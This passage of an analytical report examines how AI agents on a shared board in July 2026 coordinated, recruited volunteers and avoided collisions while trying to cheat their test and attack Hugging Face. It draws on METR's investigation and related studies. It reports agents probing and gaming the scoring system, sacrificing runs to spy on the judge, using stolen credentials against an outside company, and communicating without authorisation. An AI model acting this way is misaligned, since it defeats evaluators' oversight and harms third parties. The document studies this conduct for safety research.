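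| Later agents on the July board | No sign of it | The existing board | Files, signed messages | Not investigated | Copy of the board to July 19 |
| German wiki | No sign of it | Public wiki pages | Links, answers, techniques | None among the main findings | Posts, but no reasoning |
| British test | No sign of it | Public messages on GitHub | Offer of help, accounts, instructions | None reported | Full set of transcripts, held by AISI |
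| Moltbook | Depended on the owner | Forum built for agents | Posts and comments | Unclear | Public posts |

The OpenAI cases are related, which weakens the evidence that capable agents tend to organise whenever they can reach one another. That evidence would be strong if each group had discovered teamwork separately. The research model's training links the July board to the earlier ones, and the agents after July 13 could read what the July agents had left. The wiki agents came from the same developer at about the same time.

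Training could have linked even groups that exchanged no messages. OpenAI found that some of its models had occasionally used improvised channels in training and that training then reinforced the habit. In one training run behind the research model, unauthorised communication stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to, became much more frequent. OpenAI illustrated the behaviour with an invented message in which "agent-07" gives the answer to one test question and asks for the answer to another. This closely resembles what happened on the wiki, which OpenAI's report does not explicitly mention.

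Willison offers a guess, which OpenAI has not confirmed, about why so many agents ended up on the same forgotten wiki. If they were in training at the time, agents that used the wiki may have scored better, and training may then have taught later versions of the model to look there. In that case, the thousands of posts would be a poor measure of how easily agents find one another without such training.

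The British test is the best evidence from outside this family. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, so OpenAI's training cannot explain its offer of help. The agent is also unlikely to have read about OpenAI's boards, because Forlini reports that OpenAI's staff first explained them in public on August 5, a week after the test ended. Anthropic's own training may have taught Mythos 5 to work with other agents, but AISI's summary does not discuss this. The known cases of unprompted coordination seem to have two separate origins rather than four, and the evidence for the second comes largely from one agent's behaviour.

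The circumstances were also similar. In each case, agents faced some difficulty with their task and could write somewhere that others with the same or similar tasks could read. In May, an agent lacked a file it needed. On the wiki, agents had about a minute to answer, and many of the July agents had tasks with no solution. The British challenge was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. These conditions might lead agents to cooperate even if their training had not prepared them for it.

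Researchers would have to put models with different training into the same situation to separate the two explanations. AISI's test came close to this by accident, because seven models attempted the challenge. The only reported offer to collaborate came from Mythos 5, but that model also accounted for more than a third of the runs, so one offer is not enough evidence that it is more inclined to cooperate than the other six.

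## Who gave the orders, and how was work passed on?

The July board is the only known case with enough evidence to trace who gave work to whom. Even there, METR took time to work out the structure. It first thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of some large project, and learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that the word came from agents' handles. By then it could match almost any message to the run that sent it, which made it more confident that a handle usually belonged to a single agent.

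### The handover

The agent that asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes on the morning of July 9 had the same task and a much larger budget. METR calls it PHASEONE[big], where "[big]" replaces part of the handle that OpenAI did not want published.

PHASEONE[big] sent its request at 08:29 and promised to give credit and collaborate. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research". PHASEONE10841 compressed its notes into a file, posted it in several pieces, and explained in another message why it thought the board's shortcut to the flag would not be enough.

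PHASEONE[big] used the notes as soon as it read them. It saw that one piece of software had already been inspected and decided not to repeat the inspection. It also noticed that many agents were pursuing the same ideas separately: "We can coordinate broad coalition, but too many duplicate efforts." It therefore chose to delegate instead of trying to do everything itself. Many agents were already working on the projects it went on to coordinate.

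A large budget suits an agent to this role because a coordinator has to be there when the reports come in. If its budget runs out first, nobody collects the results or finds a replacement for an agent that has failed. A large budget also lets it read and write many messages. PHASEONE[big] knew from the notes what others had already tried, so it could hand out work that was still open. It also had a motive to coordinate, because it believed it had spoiled its own chances by looking at the flag too early, and that only a general solution, useful to many agents, could still save its run.

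METR did not test this explanation, and a large budget was not enough on its own. An agent called EARLY[big] also had a very large budget but ended up as a volunteer in someone else's experiment.

PHASEONE10841 stayed active after the handover and had enough budget left to try a tool that other agents developed later that day. It had given its successor, PHASEONE[big], information and advice, but METR reports no message in which it told the rest of the board to follow PHASEONE[big]. The successor still had to get other agents to accept its assignments.

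### What an assignment looked like

At 09:41, PHASEONE[big] proposed to split a job with an agent called CAP8727NEW. It suggested some parts for CAP8727NEW, kept others for itself, and asked it to avoid duplicating work. Forty minutes later it gave a further part to an agent called 51757. The whole assignment fitted into one folder name, with these elements:

| Element | As written | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
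| Type | `zzASSIGN` | This message is an assignment |
| Sender and recipient | `PHASEONE[big]_TO51757` | From PHASEONE[big] to 51757 |
| Time | `OS1021` | 10:21 UTC |
| Budget | `HAVE[small budget]` | Probably what 51757 had left; the exact figure is secret |
| Remit | `PLEASE_TAKE`, then a list | The parts of the job that 51757 should do |
| Limits | `AVOID`, then a list | The parts that CAP8727NEW and PHASEONE[big] had taken |
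| Report | `REPORT_zzANSWER51757PHASEASSIGN` | The label under which to post the answer |

The list of things to avoid is the most useful part for a team without a shared plan. From it, 51757 could learn where the neighbouring pieces of work were and who had them, without searching the board. The label at the end served as a return address, because PHASEONE[big] could look for new folders that began with it.

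PHASEONE[big] picked 51757 for the job itself. Under Smith's contract net, it would have announced the job and waited for bids. It said "please", set no deadline, and could not have enforced the request if 51757 had ignored it.

As the board grew, it became harder to find an answer among thousands of other entries, so some agents created mailboxes, which were folders reserved for messages to one agent. The first known mailbox appeared on the evening of July 9, and nobody ever posted in it. About five hours later, 23619E had the same idea, apparently independently, and told other agents how to use its mailbox. Another agent later came across a mailbox, copied the idea within minutes, and eventually had 124 entries in its own. The practice spread because agents saw it and found it useful; no coordinator told them to adopt it.

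### Coordinator, owners and helpers

By about 13:00 on July 9, four and a half hours after introducing itself, PHASEONE[big] had sent 31 assignments. Nine were about the job it had begun to divide with CAP8727NEW and 51757. It sent hundreds of assignments over its whole run.

Some recipients became owners, responsible for an entire workstream. PHASEONE[big] appointed 33340B and OUR50414, and later 36861, as owners of an effort to learn how the test was scored. It told them to find other agents that could run trials, so they also acted as recruiters. This group therefore had three layers: a coordinator that set the goal, owners that organised the effort, and helpers that carried out parts of it.

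The layers were not fixed ranks. PHASEONE[big] did some of the technical work itself, and at about 12:43 on July 9 it posted its findings and asked two other agents to audit them. Another agent, 49903, had come up with the idea behind the scoring workstream, and several agents had tried it before PHASEONE[big] made it a priority.

Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. METR looked at 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had at some point received work that came from PHASEONE[big], directly or through other agents. The sample was small. An agent also counted if it received just one such assignment during a long run, so the result does not mean that PHASEONE[big] directed 30% of the group at any one time.

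METR also estimates that PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods. Its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, as it became less active and other coordinators became more active. These figures are rough because METR compared counts from two different ways of recognising an assignment. They also leave out work that PHASEONE[big] caused indirectly, when the owners it had appointed gave their own instructions.

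### One workstream from start to finish

The attempt to understand container resets began without a coordinator, when 10147 reported its reset and other agents added their own cases. MIFF46393 named these updates RESETWATCH. When OUR057A wrongly forecast the next resets, it also told a team on a related project to prepare for them. Any agent could address a team this way, even if it had no role there.

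PHASEONE[big] eventually took an interest and assigned the workstream to US58. US58 was to find either a harmless way to cause the kind of restart the agents wanted or evidence that resets followed a schedule. It tried many approaches but had made little progress when the large waves of resets came on the night of July 10 to 11.

C99AD was the first to respond to those waves by trying to build an automatic log, but its system never worked. It produced only accidental entries, and C99AD apologised to the board for them. NEWSIG then took up the work and built the program that posted at regular intervals. One of the program's first entries has a timestamp of 20:59 on July 11 in its name. NEWSIG also designed the program to help decide between several explanations of how resets worked.

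The posts stopped early on July 12. METR did not confirm in detail that the log had worked as NEWSIG hoped. Many runs ended that same morning, so the posts may have stopped for a reason other than a reset.

METR mentions no assignment from US58 or PHASEONE[big] to NEWSIG, which apparently chose this work itself. The workstream had an official owner, but a volunteer produced the first working log. This doesn't prove that volunteers generally did better than owners, because NEWSIG could learn from two large waves of resets that had not yet happened when US58 began.

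Agents could also influence the group without owning a workstream or building anything. ARC23991NEW measured the interval between the two large waves and predicted another after a similar interval. It warned agents in the scoring workstream and persuaded them to speed up their plans, although no wave came at the predicted time.

### Lanes and later coordinators

When the group turned to Hugging Face, other agents did most of the coordinating. On July 9, PHASEONE10841 had asked the board whether anyone had login credentials for the platform. METR thinks MARB051 then gave the search to 38148c, because 38148c's reaction to finding credentials was that it had to report to "MARB". After 38148c found a way in on July 11, MARB051 left its previous project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the effort.

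That afternoon, JAN183411 gained the deeper access that drew most of the board's attention, and quickly became a leading coordinator. Like PHASEONE[big], it had a large budget, and it had noted in its reasoning that it could use the budget to help others. LILY was another coordinator. These agents assigned others to "lanes", the board's word for strands of work that different agents specialised in.

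Agents also chose lanes for themselves. One that had just found the board thought, "Maybe we should join reset orchestration lane." METR often saw agents join existing lanes without much thought about whether this would help with their own task. Some agents asked for work, as when JANFE78 offered to help FEBFE78B with testing and asked for part of the route. At the end, when Hugging Face had revoked a credential, an agent reported to the board that its lane was dead.

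PHASEONE[big] was only a minor coordinator in this period. It asked an agent called 5323 to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test. It stated the goal, acknowledged that a link was unlikely, told 5323 to report negative results too, and named others to coordinate with. The agents that looked into this found no link. PHASEONE[big] then seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face, though its transcript ends soon afterwards. Reports from the agents doing the work could therefore change a coordinator's plans, as in a functioning team.

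On July 13, after many runs had suddenly ended, including those of the attack's leading coordinators, CDA23 coordinated much of the remaining work. METR describes a deliberate handover only for PHASEONE10841 and PHASEONE[big]. The later coordinators seem to have gained their positions by making a discovery, setting up a place to work, or remaining after others had gone.

### How much of the traffic was coordination?

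Leaving aside files and entries that METR could not classify, the full breakdown of messages for July 7 to 13 is as follows:

| Class | Messages | Share | Typical openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 53% | ANSWER, INFO, IDEA, URGENT |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 27% | ASK, REQ, HELP |
| Results | 6,716 | 10% | RESULT, DONE, OFFER |
| Coordination | 3,810 | 5% | ASSIGN, PLAN, HOLD, GO |
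| Automated logs | 3,115 | 4% | Posts made by agents' programs |

The total is 70,288. METR's other figure, about 63,000 separate messages, is the sum of the first three classes.

The 5% figure for coordination is a poor measure of how many orders agents gave. The class includes plans, confirmations and requests to pause, which are not assignments, and it misses assignments that open with a different word. For example, PHASEONE[big]'s message to 5323 began with "R", for reply, so the sorting rules would put it under information. If PHASEONE[big] sent at least 200 assignments, and these were about 10% of all assignments in its active periods, then agents sent at least 2,000 in those periods alone. That would be more than half the size of the coordination class, so many assignments were probably sorted into other classes.

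A few orders can also lead to a lot of work, so METR had an AI model rate how much agents changed their behaviour after reading particular messages. The highest-rated post on the board, above every assignment, was a bundle of code from the afternoon of July 9 that other agents could reuse. This is only one post, and the rating depends on an AI model's judgement, but it suggests that agents could steer the group by sharing something useful as well as by assigning work.

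Much of the traffic was between particular agents. At least 24,778 messages, more than a third of the total, were replies that named a sender or recipient. METR suspects its strict counting rule missed many others.

### A hierarchy, or something looser?

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, the agents "organized into a sprawling hierarchy" in which a "new boss" assigned jobs across the swarm. Rodriguez, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls PHASEONE10841 "basically the ringleader" of the Hugging Face hacks.

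The first description has some support. PHASEONE[big] appointed owners, who instructed other agents, and METR writes that it orchestrated hundreds of agents. But in a short summary of the investigation published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that it orchestrated "a significant fraction" of the research on cheating, which is a weaker claim than control of the whole group. Of the 30 sampled agents, 21 had no known assignment that led back to PHASEONE[big]. The second description fits less well. PHASEONE10841 founded the board and prompted the search for credentials, but METR names other agents as the attack's main coordinators.

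Only a minority of agents joined the attack because a superior had sent them. METR had AI agents examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. Of these, 25 had an assignment or a division of labour among their reasons, while 97 hoped to learn about or reach the system that scored them. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not have time to check the results closely.

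When agents did follow instructions, the sender did not need an official role. METR suggests that the agents may have taken requests on the board for genuine instructions, perhaps because they were trained to collaborate. If so, nearly any agent could give orders that others would follow, which would help explain why so many gave orders and why no single chain of command formed.

The true structure may have been even looser, because METR warns that the AI agents it used for its analysis may have exaggerated how well coordinated the July agents were. METR also searched all the transcripts for team structures, but had no time to read and use much of the results.

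Several overlapping organisation charts describe the group better than a single one. PHASEONE[big] had a network of owners and helpers, the Hugging Face effort had coordinators and lanes, and agents with identical tasks had their own small teams. Agents moved between these groups, as MARB051 did on July 11, and the charts changed within days or hours.

Even several charts leave out much of the activity, because agents also found work and help through open requests and offers. Any agent could ask and any agent could respond, as in a market, but they rarely demanded anything in return. METR found only a few explicit trades, such as one in which two agents agreed to watch each other's files. The group is best described as an open exchange of requests, findings and help, within which some agents built short-lived hierarchies. On the first evening, the group was little more than this exchange.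 The hierarchies became important from July 9, when PHASEONE[big] began to hand out work, and several agents were heading them by the time the attack on Hugging Face peaked.

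## How do agents recruit others, and why do the recruits agree?

The agents that PHASEONE[big] and other coordinators recruited in July 2026 already had their own tasks and budgets, so they had something to give up, unlike new members added to a team in more usual ways. Some projects required an agent to risk its own task to benefit the others, and many agents agreed.

### Starting, hiring and persuading

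The simplest way for an agent to get help is to start a new agent. METR's investigators used agents to read the July transcripts, and those agents often managed large trees of sub-agents. A sub-agent starts with the prompt its caller wrote, so it has no earlier task that could conflict with the job.

A system can also hire from a pool of ready-made agents. *From Skills to Talent* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes OneManCompany, which organises agents like a firm whose only human is the chief executive. When a project needs a skill that the staff lack, an agent acting as human resources manager searches an online "Talent Market" of packages, each containing an agent's instructions, tools and test results. The manager ranks the candidates by skills and community ratings, the human chooses from the shortlist, and software installs the new agent. Each agent is reviewed after every three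 projects. An agent that fails three reviews in a row goes on an improvement plan, and it is removed if it fails again.

OneManCompany completed 84.67% of the work in a benchmark of 50 software projects, compared with 69.19% for the best earlier result, at a cost of about $6.91 per project. This is weak evidence that hiring helps, because the system also required a supervisor to approve each part of the work and used a newer Claude model than the runner-up. Yu and colleagues did not test the system's features separately. They describe no step at which a candidate could decline, and the candidates are packages on a market, so they have no unfinished task to leave when they are hired.

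An agent has to persuade another agent to help when that agent is already working on its own task. The recruiter cannot write the other agent's instructions or take over its budget, so it can only send a message that gives the agent a reason to act. If the agent agrees, the recruiter cannot ensure that it follows through.

### Experiments that could end a run

The July recruiters mainly wanted volunteers for what METR calls self-risking experiments, which may ruin an agent's own run but give the others information. Many of these concerned scoring, which normally began only after an agent's run had ended. Agent 49903 realised that an agent could arrange for a message to reach the board after its run ended, so the others could learn from its scoring even though the agent itself never would. If something went wrong, the experiment could interrupt the scoring and make the agent fail its task.

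Soon after 49903 proposed the idea on July 9, several agents near the end of their budgets became the first to try it, without being recruited. Some set off false alarms and apologised to the board. A few received a message from the real scoring, but they usually learned little more from it than that scoring was under way.

Agent 49903, which had invented the method, prepared a more ambitious version for its own submission but removed the experiment minutes before submitting. It had estimated the risk of failing its task at more than 10%, and shortly afterwards at perhaps more than 20%, and saw too little benefit to justify that risk.

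Interest faded until PHASEONE[big] took up the project. It appointed owners and told them to recruit agents that were running out of budget. Such an agent has little time left to solve its own task, so it gives up less by volunteering.

Recruiters could make a similar argument to agents that considered themselves "poisoned". These agents had seen their task's flag through the shortcut and believed the judge would fail them for it whatever they did next.

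### Four recruits

The recruiters found several volunteers on July 10, but none of the volunteers seems to have sent a message after submitting. Early on July 11, the recruiters enlisted URI23816B, which the others soon considered especially promising. A dozen or more agents offered suggestions or files for its experiment, and about six gave it substantial technical help. After it submitted, the board received the beginning of the command that started the scoring program. The group had hoped to learn much more, including whether the agent had passed. Still, later agents used the result to design more precise experiments, so the help URI23816B received and the information it left both count as functional coordination.

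KAM1196A was harder to persuade. It promised to take part in an attempt to trigger a reset, reasoning: "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent, ARVO36861B, urged it to keep its promise, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted that its instinct was against throwing away its remaining budget, but that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead, and it decided to keep its word.

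METR's investigators could not tell from the analysis they had whether the experiment took place. They added this episode after leaving OpenAI's premises, and had to piece together the message from ARVO36861B from two fragments.

EARLY[big] was an unusual case because it still had a very large budget. It worried that ending its run early would give up its own chance in exchange for information that only the team could use. Others urged it on with "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It agreed, reasoning that sacrifice was rational because its own prospects might already be close to zero. METR found this case late in its investigation and could not determine how the experiment went.

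An early attempt to force a reset had shown that the danger was real. An agent called 62370 asked another, 53927, to volunteer, pointing out that it would be risking only a small remaining budget. 53927 was to make a backup and announce its exact method, and the others would watch the board for news. It accepted, announced the test and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the experiment. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents went from expressing concern to warning that the loss was permanent and that nobody should repeat the test. After that, they were much more cautious about trying to force resets.

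Some requests came without pressure. In another reset experiment, the agent giving permission told the volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". The volunteer considered this and went ahead.

These cases don't show how persuasive the recruiters were overall, because METR doesn't report how many agents the recruiters approached or how many refused. An agent that ignored a request would also have left little trace on the board.

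### The reasons agents gave

METR's full results for the 100 agents that joined the Hugging Face attack in its busiest hour give a broader view of motives:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the agent's task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
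| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting part of the test | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group, or reciprocity | 21 |

These labels total 367, nearly four per agent, and people barely checked them. When METR's AI agents had to pick one main motive for each agent in the sample, they chose understanding the scorer for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%.

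Information about the scorer could help an agent with its own task and everyone else with theirs, so it would be a mistake to read the 97 as selfish and the 21 as altruistic. JAN183411, for example, hoped to find records of attempts at its own task, and added that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem". Agents also gave up much less by joining the attack than by ending their runs, so the reasons for joining may differ from the reasons for volunteering.

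### Nothing left to lose?

Recruiters most often argued that the agent they were recruiting had already lost. This argument clearly influenced EARLY[big], while 49903, which still expected to pass, declined to take the risk.

But an agent that cared only about its own score, and was sure that score would be zero, would have no reason either to volunteer or to refuse. In a reset experiment it might still hope to gain, because agents believed that a reset could make their impossible tasks solvable. A scoring experiment offered no such hope, because the volunteer's run would end before the result arrived. Self-interest can therefore explain why these agents did not resist more, but they must have had some other motive for volunteering.

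The argument also depended on the group's false belief about the judge. A poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had already seen, so EARLY[big] was probably giving up a pass when it thought it was giving up almost nothing. The recruiters were not deceiving anyone, because they shared the mistake.

### Altruism, trade and free-riding

Many agents helped others without clear benefit to themselves. One agent preparing a scoring experiment noted that it would not see the result after its run ended, and called the effort altruistic. Another worried that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to agents with their own deadlines.

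Agents very rarely made explicit trades, which suggests that they did not help mainly to get help in return. The prospect of a trade could hardly have attracted volunteers for the scoring experiments anyway, because no one can return a favour to an agent whose run has ended.

METR also noticed no free-riding. An agent could have worked only on its own task while encouraging others to do the work that helped everyone, or persuaded agents with different tasks to work on its task instead. Agents did prefer work that would help with their own tasks, and a small fraction never worked on anything else. The investigators may have missed some free-riding, because an agent that reads the board and contributes nothing leaves few messages. Their analysis agents also tended to side with the agents they were reading about, which could make the group look more generous than it was.

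Language models do not always share so freely. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a game in which each agent needs information that others hold. Agents lose nothing by sending it, and all are instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Even so, some of the eight models tested withheld information. The July agents' generosity therefore needs to be explained by their particular training or situation.

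### Deference and refusal

Some recruits seem to have agreed partly because another agent told them to. KAM1196A wrote about obeying the collective, and the volunteer that accepted "permadeath" noted that the team had asked for the test. But obedience doesn't fully explain why they agreed, since recruits also needed arguments about lost scores and hundreds of beneficiaries, and KAM1196A tried to delay.

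Agents sometimes refused to go along with the group. METR describes one that inferred another agent was probably behind an account with malicious files, and stayed out of the Hugging Face attack entirely. A second agent continued with the attack but refused to use a key that could have shut down or deleted the company's machines. Such restraint was rare. Because these agents objected to harming outsiders, their refusals are weak evidence of how an agent would respond if asked to sacrifice only its own run.

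OpenAI's training in collaboration could have produced either altruism or deference, so it is not a rival explanation to them. An agent that had learned to complete joint tasks might come to value its peers' success, or it might just learn to do what other agents ask. Its behaviour would look the same either way as long as the requests were useful to the group.

### Do copies help one another because they are copies?

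Most of the July agents ran on the same model, so an agent might have regarded another's success as its own. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested whether models think this way. They told five openly available models about an identical copy running elsewhere and asked whether the copy was the model itself, and fewer than 1% of answers were yes. The models also had to decide whether to approve their own shutdown and replacement. If anything, they were less willing to approve when an identical copy would take over (47% of answers) than when the replacement was an unrelated system (58%).

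Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues stating what "I" refers to. Some versions learned to identify with something copies can share, such as their weights (the numbers that make up the model), their model family, their goal or their preferences. These versions accepted replacement by an identical copy in 74 to 95% of answers, although the dialogues expressed no wishes and recommended no actions. Models do not necessarily regard their copies as themselves, but a small amount of training can make them do so.

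Nobody has tested whether OpenAI's training had a similar effect. In the reasoning METR quotes, the July agents mostly call the others "peers" or a "collective", which suggests membership in a group more than a single shared self. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) gives another reason for caution. In a game where players decide how much to contribute to a common pot, telling models they were playing against themselves increased cooperation in some cases and reduced it in others.

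The recruiters' similarity to the recruits could still have helped in a simpler way. An argument that persuades one copy will probably persuade another in the same position, whether or not either cares that they are copies.

### A tribe rather than a swarm?

Morris (2026) offers a group-level explanation in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, arguing that the July agents behaved more like a human tribe than a swarm. Members of a swarm react to their neighbours and need no shared rules, whereas a tribe holds together through three instincts. People imitate their peers, which creates norms. They emulate prestigious members, which creates shared ideals and a readiness to sacrifice for the group. They also want to preserve traditions, which creates lasting institutions.

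The first of these fits the evidence well. Agents often joined a line of work with little thought about whether it would help them, and one that knew the attack was out of bounds reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The appeal to KAM1196A to honour its promise also relied on a norm, as well as on costs and benefits. An explanation based only on each agent's prospects would leave out these influences.

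There is less evidence that prestige motivated the sacrifices. In their recorded reasoning, the volunteers mention lost scores, useful information and the team's wishes, but not admiration for a leader or for earlier volunteers. Morris also writes that the three kinds of behaviour emerged in the same order as in human evolution. But it isn't clear that the concern for continuity came last, because PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to a successor on the morning of July 9, when the first scoring experiments were only beginning. The comparison also doesn't establish the cause, since models that have learned from human writing or from teamwork exercises could reproduce tribal behaviour without anything like the instincts behind it.

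Three factors together best explain why the recruits agreed: their own tasks seemed hopeless, so they had little to lose by volunteering; they were inclined to help or comply; and a direct request prompted them to act. The transcripts cannot show how much each factor contributed, because the recruiters mostly approached agents for which all three were present.

### How an experiment could separate the explanations

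*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) measures such influences separately. In its simulation, five agents live off a shared fishery and vote on its laws. In one test, agents from eight models voted on the same law, which would permanently remove one named agent. Rehm varied the scarcity of fish and a short note added to the prompt. Without a note, agents voted for their own removal 4% of the time when fish were plentiful and 34% of the time when the lake could not feed everyone. Under the same scarcity, a note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about acting in one's own interest lowered it to 2.5%.

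The duty note made almost no difference when fish were plentiful and a sacrifice would have saved nobody, so the agents responded to whether their removal would do any good as well as to the wording. If the July agents were similar, the recruiters' messages may have mattered as much as any settled willingness to help. But the agents in the fishery were voting in a game and had no separate task to lose.

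An experiment on recruitment could give an agent a harmless task and then send it a message asking for a test that would end its run. A script should write the message, so that every agent receives the same request. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a similar control in a game about preventing a shared loss, where one model plays beside five partners that follow fixed rules. The researchers would then change one feature of the situation at a time:

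| Explanation | What to change | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Whether the agent's own task looks solvable | More agents agree when it looks lost |
| Altruism | How many others the result would help | Fewer agree when it would help nobody |
| Deference | Whether a known coordinator or a stranger asks | More agree with the coordinator, even if the test is useless |
| Training | Whether the model has practised working with other agents | More agree after such practice |
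| Likeness | Whether the result would help copies or other models | More agree to help copies |

Some combinations would also need testing, because a lost task may matter only when somebody else stands to benefit. The researchers should count refusals, and record both whether agents promise to carry out the test and whether they do. They should also include a group that receives no request, to see how many agents volunteer anyway, as some did on July 9.

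Outsiders could make most of these comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that some of the July agents ran on. To test the effect of OpenAI's own training, they would need the company to provide versions of a model trained with and without the collaboration exercises.

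## How do agents check on one another and avoid collisions?

Agents that have agreed to work together can still overwrite or duplicate one another's work, wait for a result that never comes, or overload a machine they share. In one experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117.

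### Lessons from computer networks

Networks of computers have the same problems, and Mieczkowski and colleagues use the theory of such networks to predict where teams of agents will lose time. The basic limits apply to both, but the match isn't perfect, because computers usually fail in well-defined ways, whereas an agent's mistakes may look like finished work.

Some waiting is unavoidable, because certain steps need the results of others. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the limit. If a share *p* of the work can proceed in parallel and *s* agents divide that share equally, the team can be at most

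S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast as one agent. Five agents can therefore be up to 3.6 times as fast when 90% of the work can proceed in parallel, but only 1.2 times as fast when 20% can. The formula ignores the time that agents lose to messages and conflicts, so it describes the best case.

To measure those losses, Mieczkowski and colleagues had teams of up to five agents share twenty programming subtasks. The researchers either assigned the subtasks in advance or let the agents choose their own and discuss the choice in messages. With assigned subtasks, the median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent. When the agents chose, it was 0.88 times, so a single agent would typically have finished sooner. The median number of failed tests was 4 with assigned subtasks and 19 when the agents chose.

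The self-coordinating agents wrote to the same file at the same time, overwrote files their teammates had written, and started writing functions before the parts those functions depended on existed. They also sent more messages and spent more rounds talking without completing anything. Their one advantage was that a free agent could take over work from a slow one, so the slowest agent typically lagged 1.42 seconds behind the average in each round, compared with 2.64 seconds when assignments were fixed.

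The teams with assigned subtasks benefited from the researchers' advance knowledge of all twenty subtasks and how they depended on one another. A spontaneous team lacks that help, and an agent acting as manager might not have divided the work as well.

### A shared plan that agents can revise

*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could maintain such a plan themselves. Their system, LATTE, gives a team a task graph, which is a list of subtasks with links showing which must come before others. A lead agent draws up the first version, and worker agents carry out the subtasks and propose changes to the graph as they learn more.

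Suppose the five agents checking a book's references used LATTE. The lead lists the four chapters as subtasks, plus a final merge that becomes available only when all the chapters are complete. When a worker claims chapter 1, the software records the claim, so other workers have to choose a different chapter. If a worker finds that chapter 2 cites many old manuscripts, it can propose a separate subtask for them, which the lead accepts or rejects. If a worker stays inactive for too long, the software alerts the lead, which can release that worker's chapter for another to claim. The lead can also assign subtasks, close them, or order an extra check of work that looks risky.

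Mieczkowski and colleagues ran 300 trials in data analysis, debugging and programming, with teams of five and two different models. They compared LATTE with several other arrangements, including a leader that assigned all the work and a group of equals without a shared plan:

| Average per trial | LATTE | Leader and workers | Equals without a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites of another agent's work | 4.3 | 22.8 | 35.4 |
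| Simultaneous edits to the same function | 1.0 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Characters that agents wrote and later discarded | 5,236 | 45,436 | 78,062 |
| Messages between agents | 20.4 | 31.4 | 34.8 |
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |

The reductions in conflict are large, but the gain in accuracy over the group of equals is small enough to be due to chance. LATTE teams also used less than half the computation of either alternative, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

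Much of the benefit came from being able to revise the plan. When the researchers froze the graph after the planning stage, accuracy fell to 57.6%. The loss occurred in data analysis and debugging, where agents discovered some of the work along the way. In the programming task, the instructions listed every function, and teams with frozen and revisable plans both scored 40%.

The leads used their supervisory powers selectively. They released a stalled subtask in 36% of trials and ordered an extra check in 19%, more often when the work was difficult. People had written LATTE's rules and software enforced them, whereas the agents of July 2026 had to make up their own.

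### Owners, holds and vetoes

As the July board grew, its agents began sharing files, machines and programs, mostly for their attempts to cheat the test. METR found that they developed a small vocabulary to avoid interfering with one another. An "owner" was the agent in charge of a file or a line of work. Agents used HOLD to ask others to pause or to announce that they would pause themselves, VETO to reject a proposed action, STOP to call for an end to an action, and GO to give permission. METR does not give separate counts for each word.

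LATTE's software can refuse a second claim to the same task, but a HOLD on the July board worked only if other agents read it and complied. Some agents complied even when many others did not. One noted that the owner had sent no update and that others were violating the hold, but still decided to abide by it.

The clearest success involved a small team whose members went by single letters. The team kept a file in a shared store, and only its owner, B, was supposed to write to it. Then the file disappeared, and B did not respond. D had its own copy, which it tested while it considered what to do. It thought of contacting A or E, and asked itself, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It then looked for a precedent and found that C had once waited before making an emergency replacement, so D decided to do the same and to announce a countdown first. Nobody vetoed the plan, and D uploaded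 its copy. When B returned, it thanked D for taking over and said it would pause its own writes and only monitor the file.

D could not tell whether B had stopped for good or was about to return and write a conflicting version, a familiar problem in computer networks. The countdown gave B a chance to object, and B's later HOLD meant the file had a single writer again. In LATTE, the lead would have released B's task. D and B achieved much the same result without a lead, but only because B accepted the takeover.

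The same procedure can be an empty formality. Another agent posted a riskier proposal and said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it within about 40 seconds. Nobody replied, and it went ahead. The silence could hardly be taken as consent, because agents read the board between other tasks and few are likely to have seen the message in time.

A HOLD could also fail outright. One agent had asked others to leave its team's shared code alone, then found that another agent had overwritten it. It could not tell whether the other agent had been reckless or malicious. A job about to run would now execute the wrong program, so the agent planned to restore the right version quickly and post a VETO.

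Agents also watched for mistakes that might harm their colleagues, both by asking for audits and by raising alarms. PHASEONE[big], for example, asked two others to examine its findings. On the evening of July 9, ARVO66040 told others to stop a risky experiment with their own software because all the agents that had volunteered for it had gone silent. METR did not confirm that the experiment had ended their runs, but seven agents had stopped in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours.

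### Mailboxes and signatures

A veto has no effect if nobody notices it, and the board was becoming hard to read. The list of the board's entries had reached 14 megabytes by the evening of July 9, when the first mailbox appeared.

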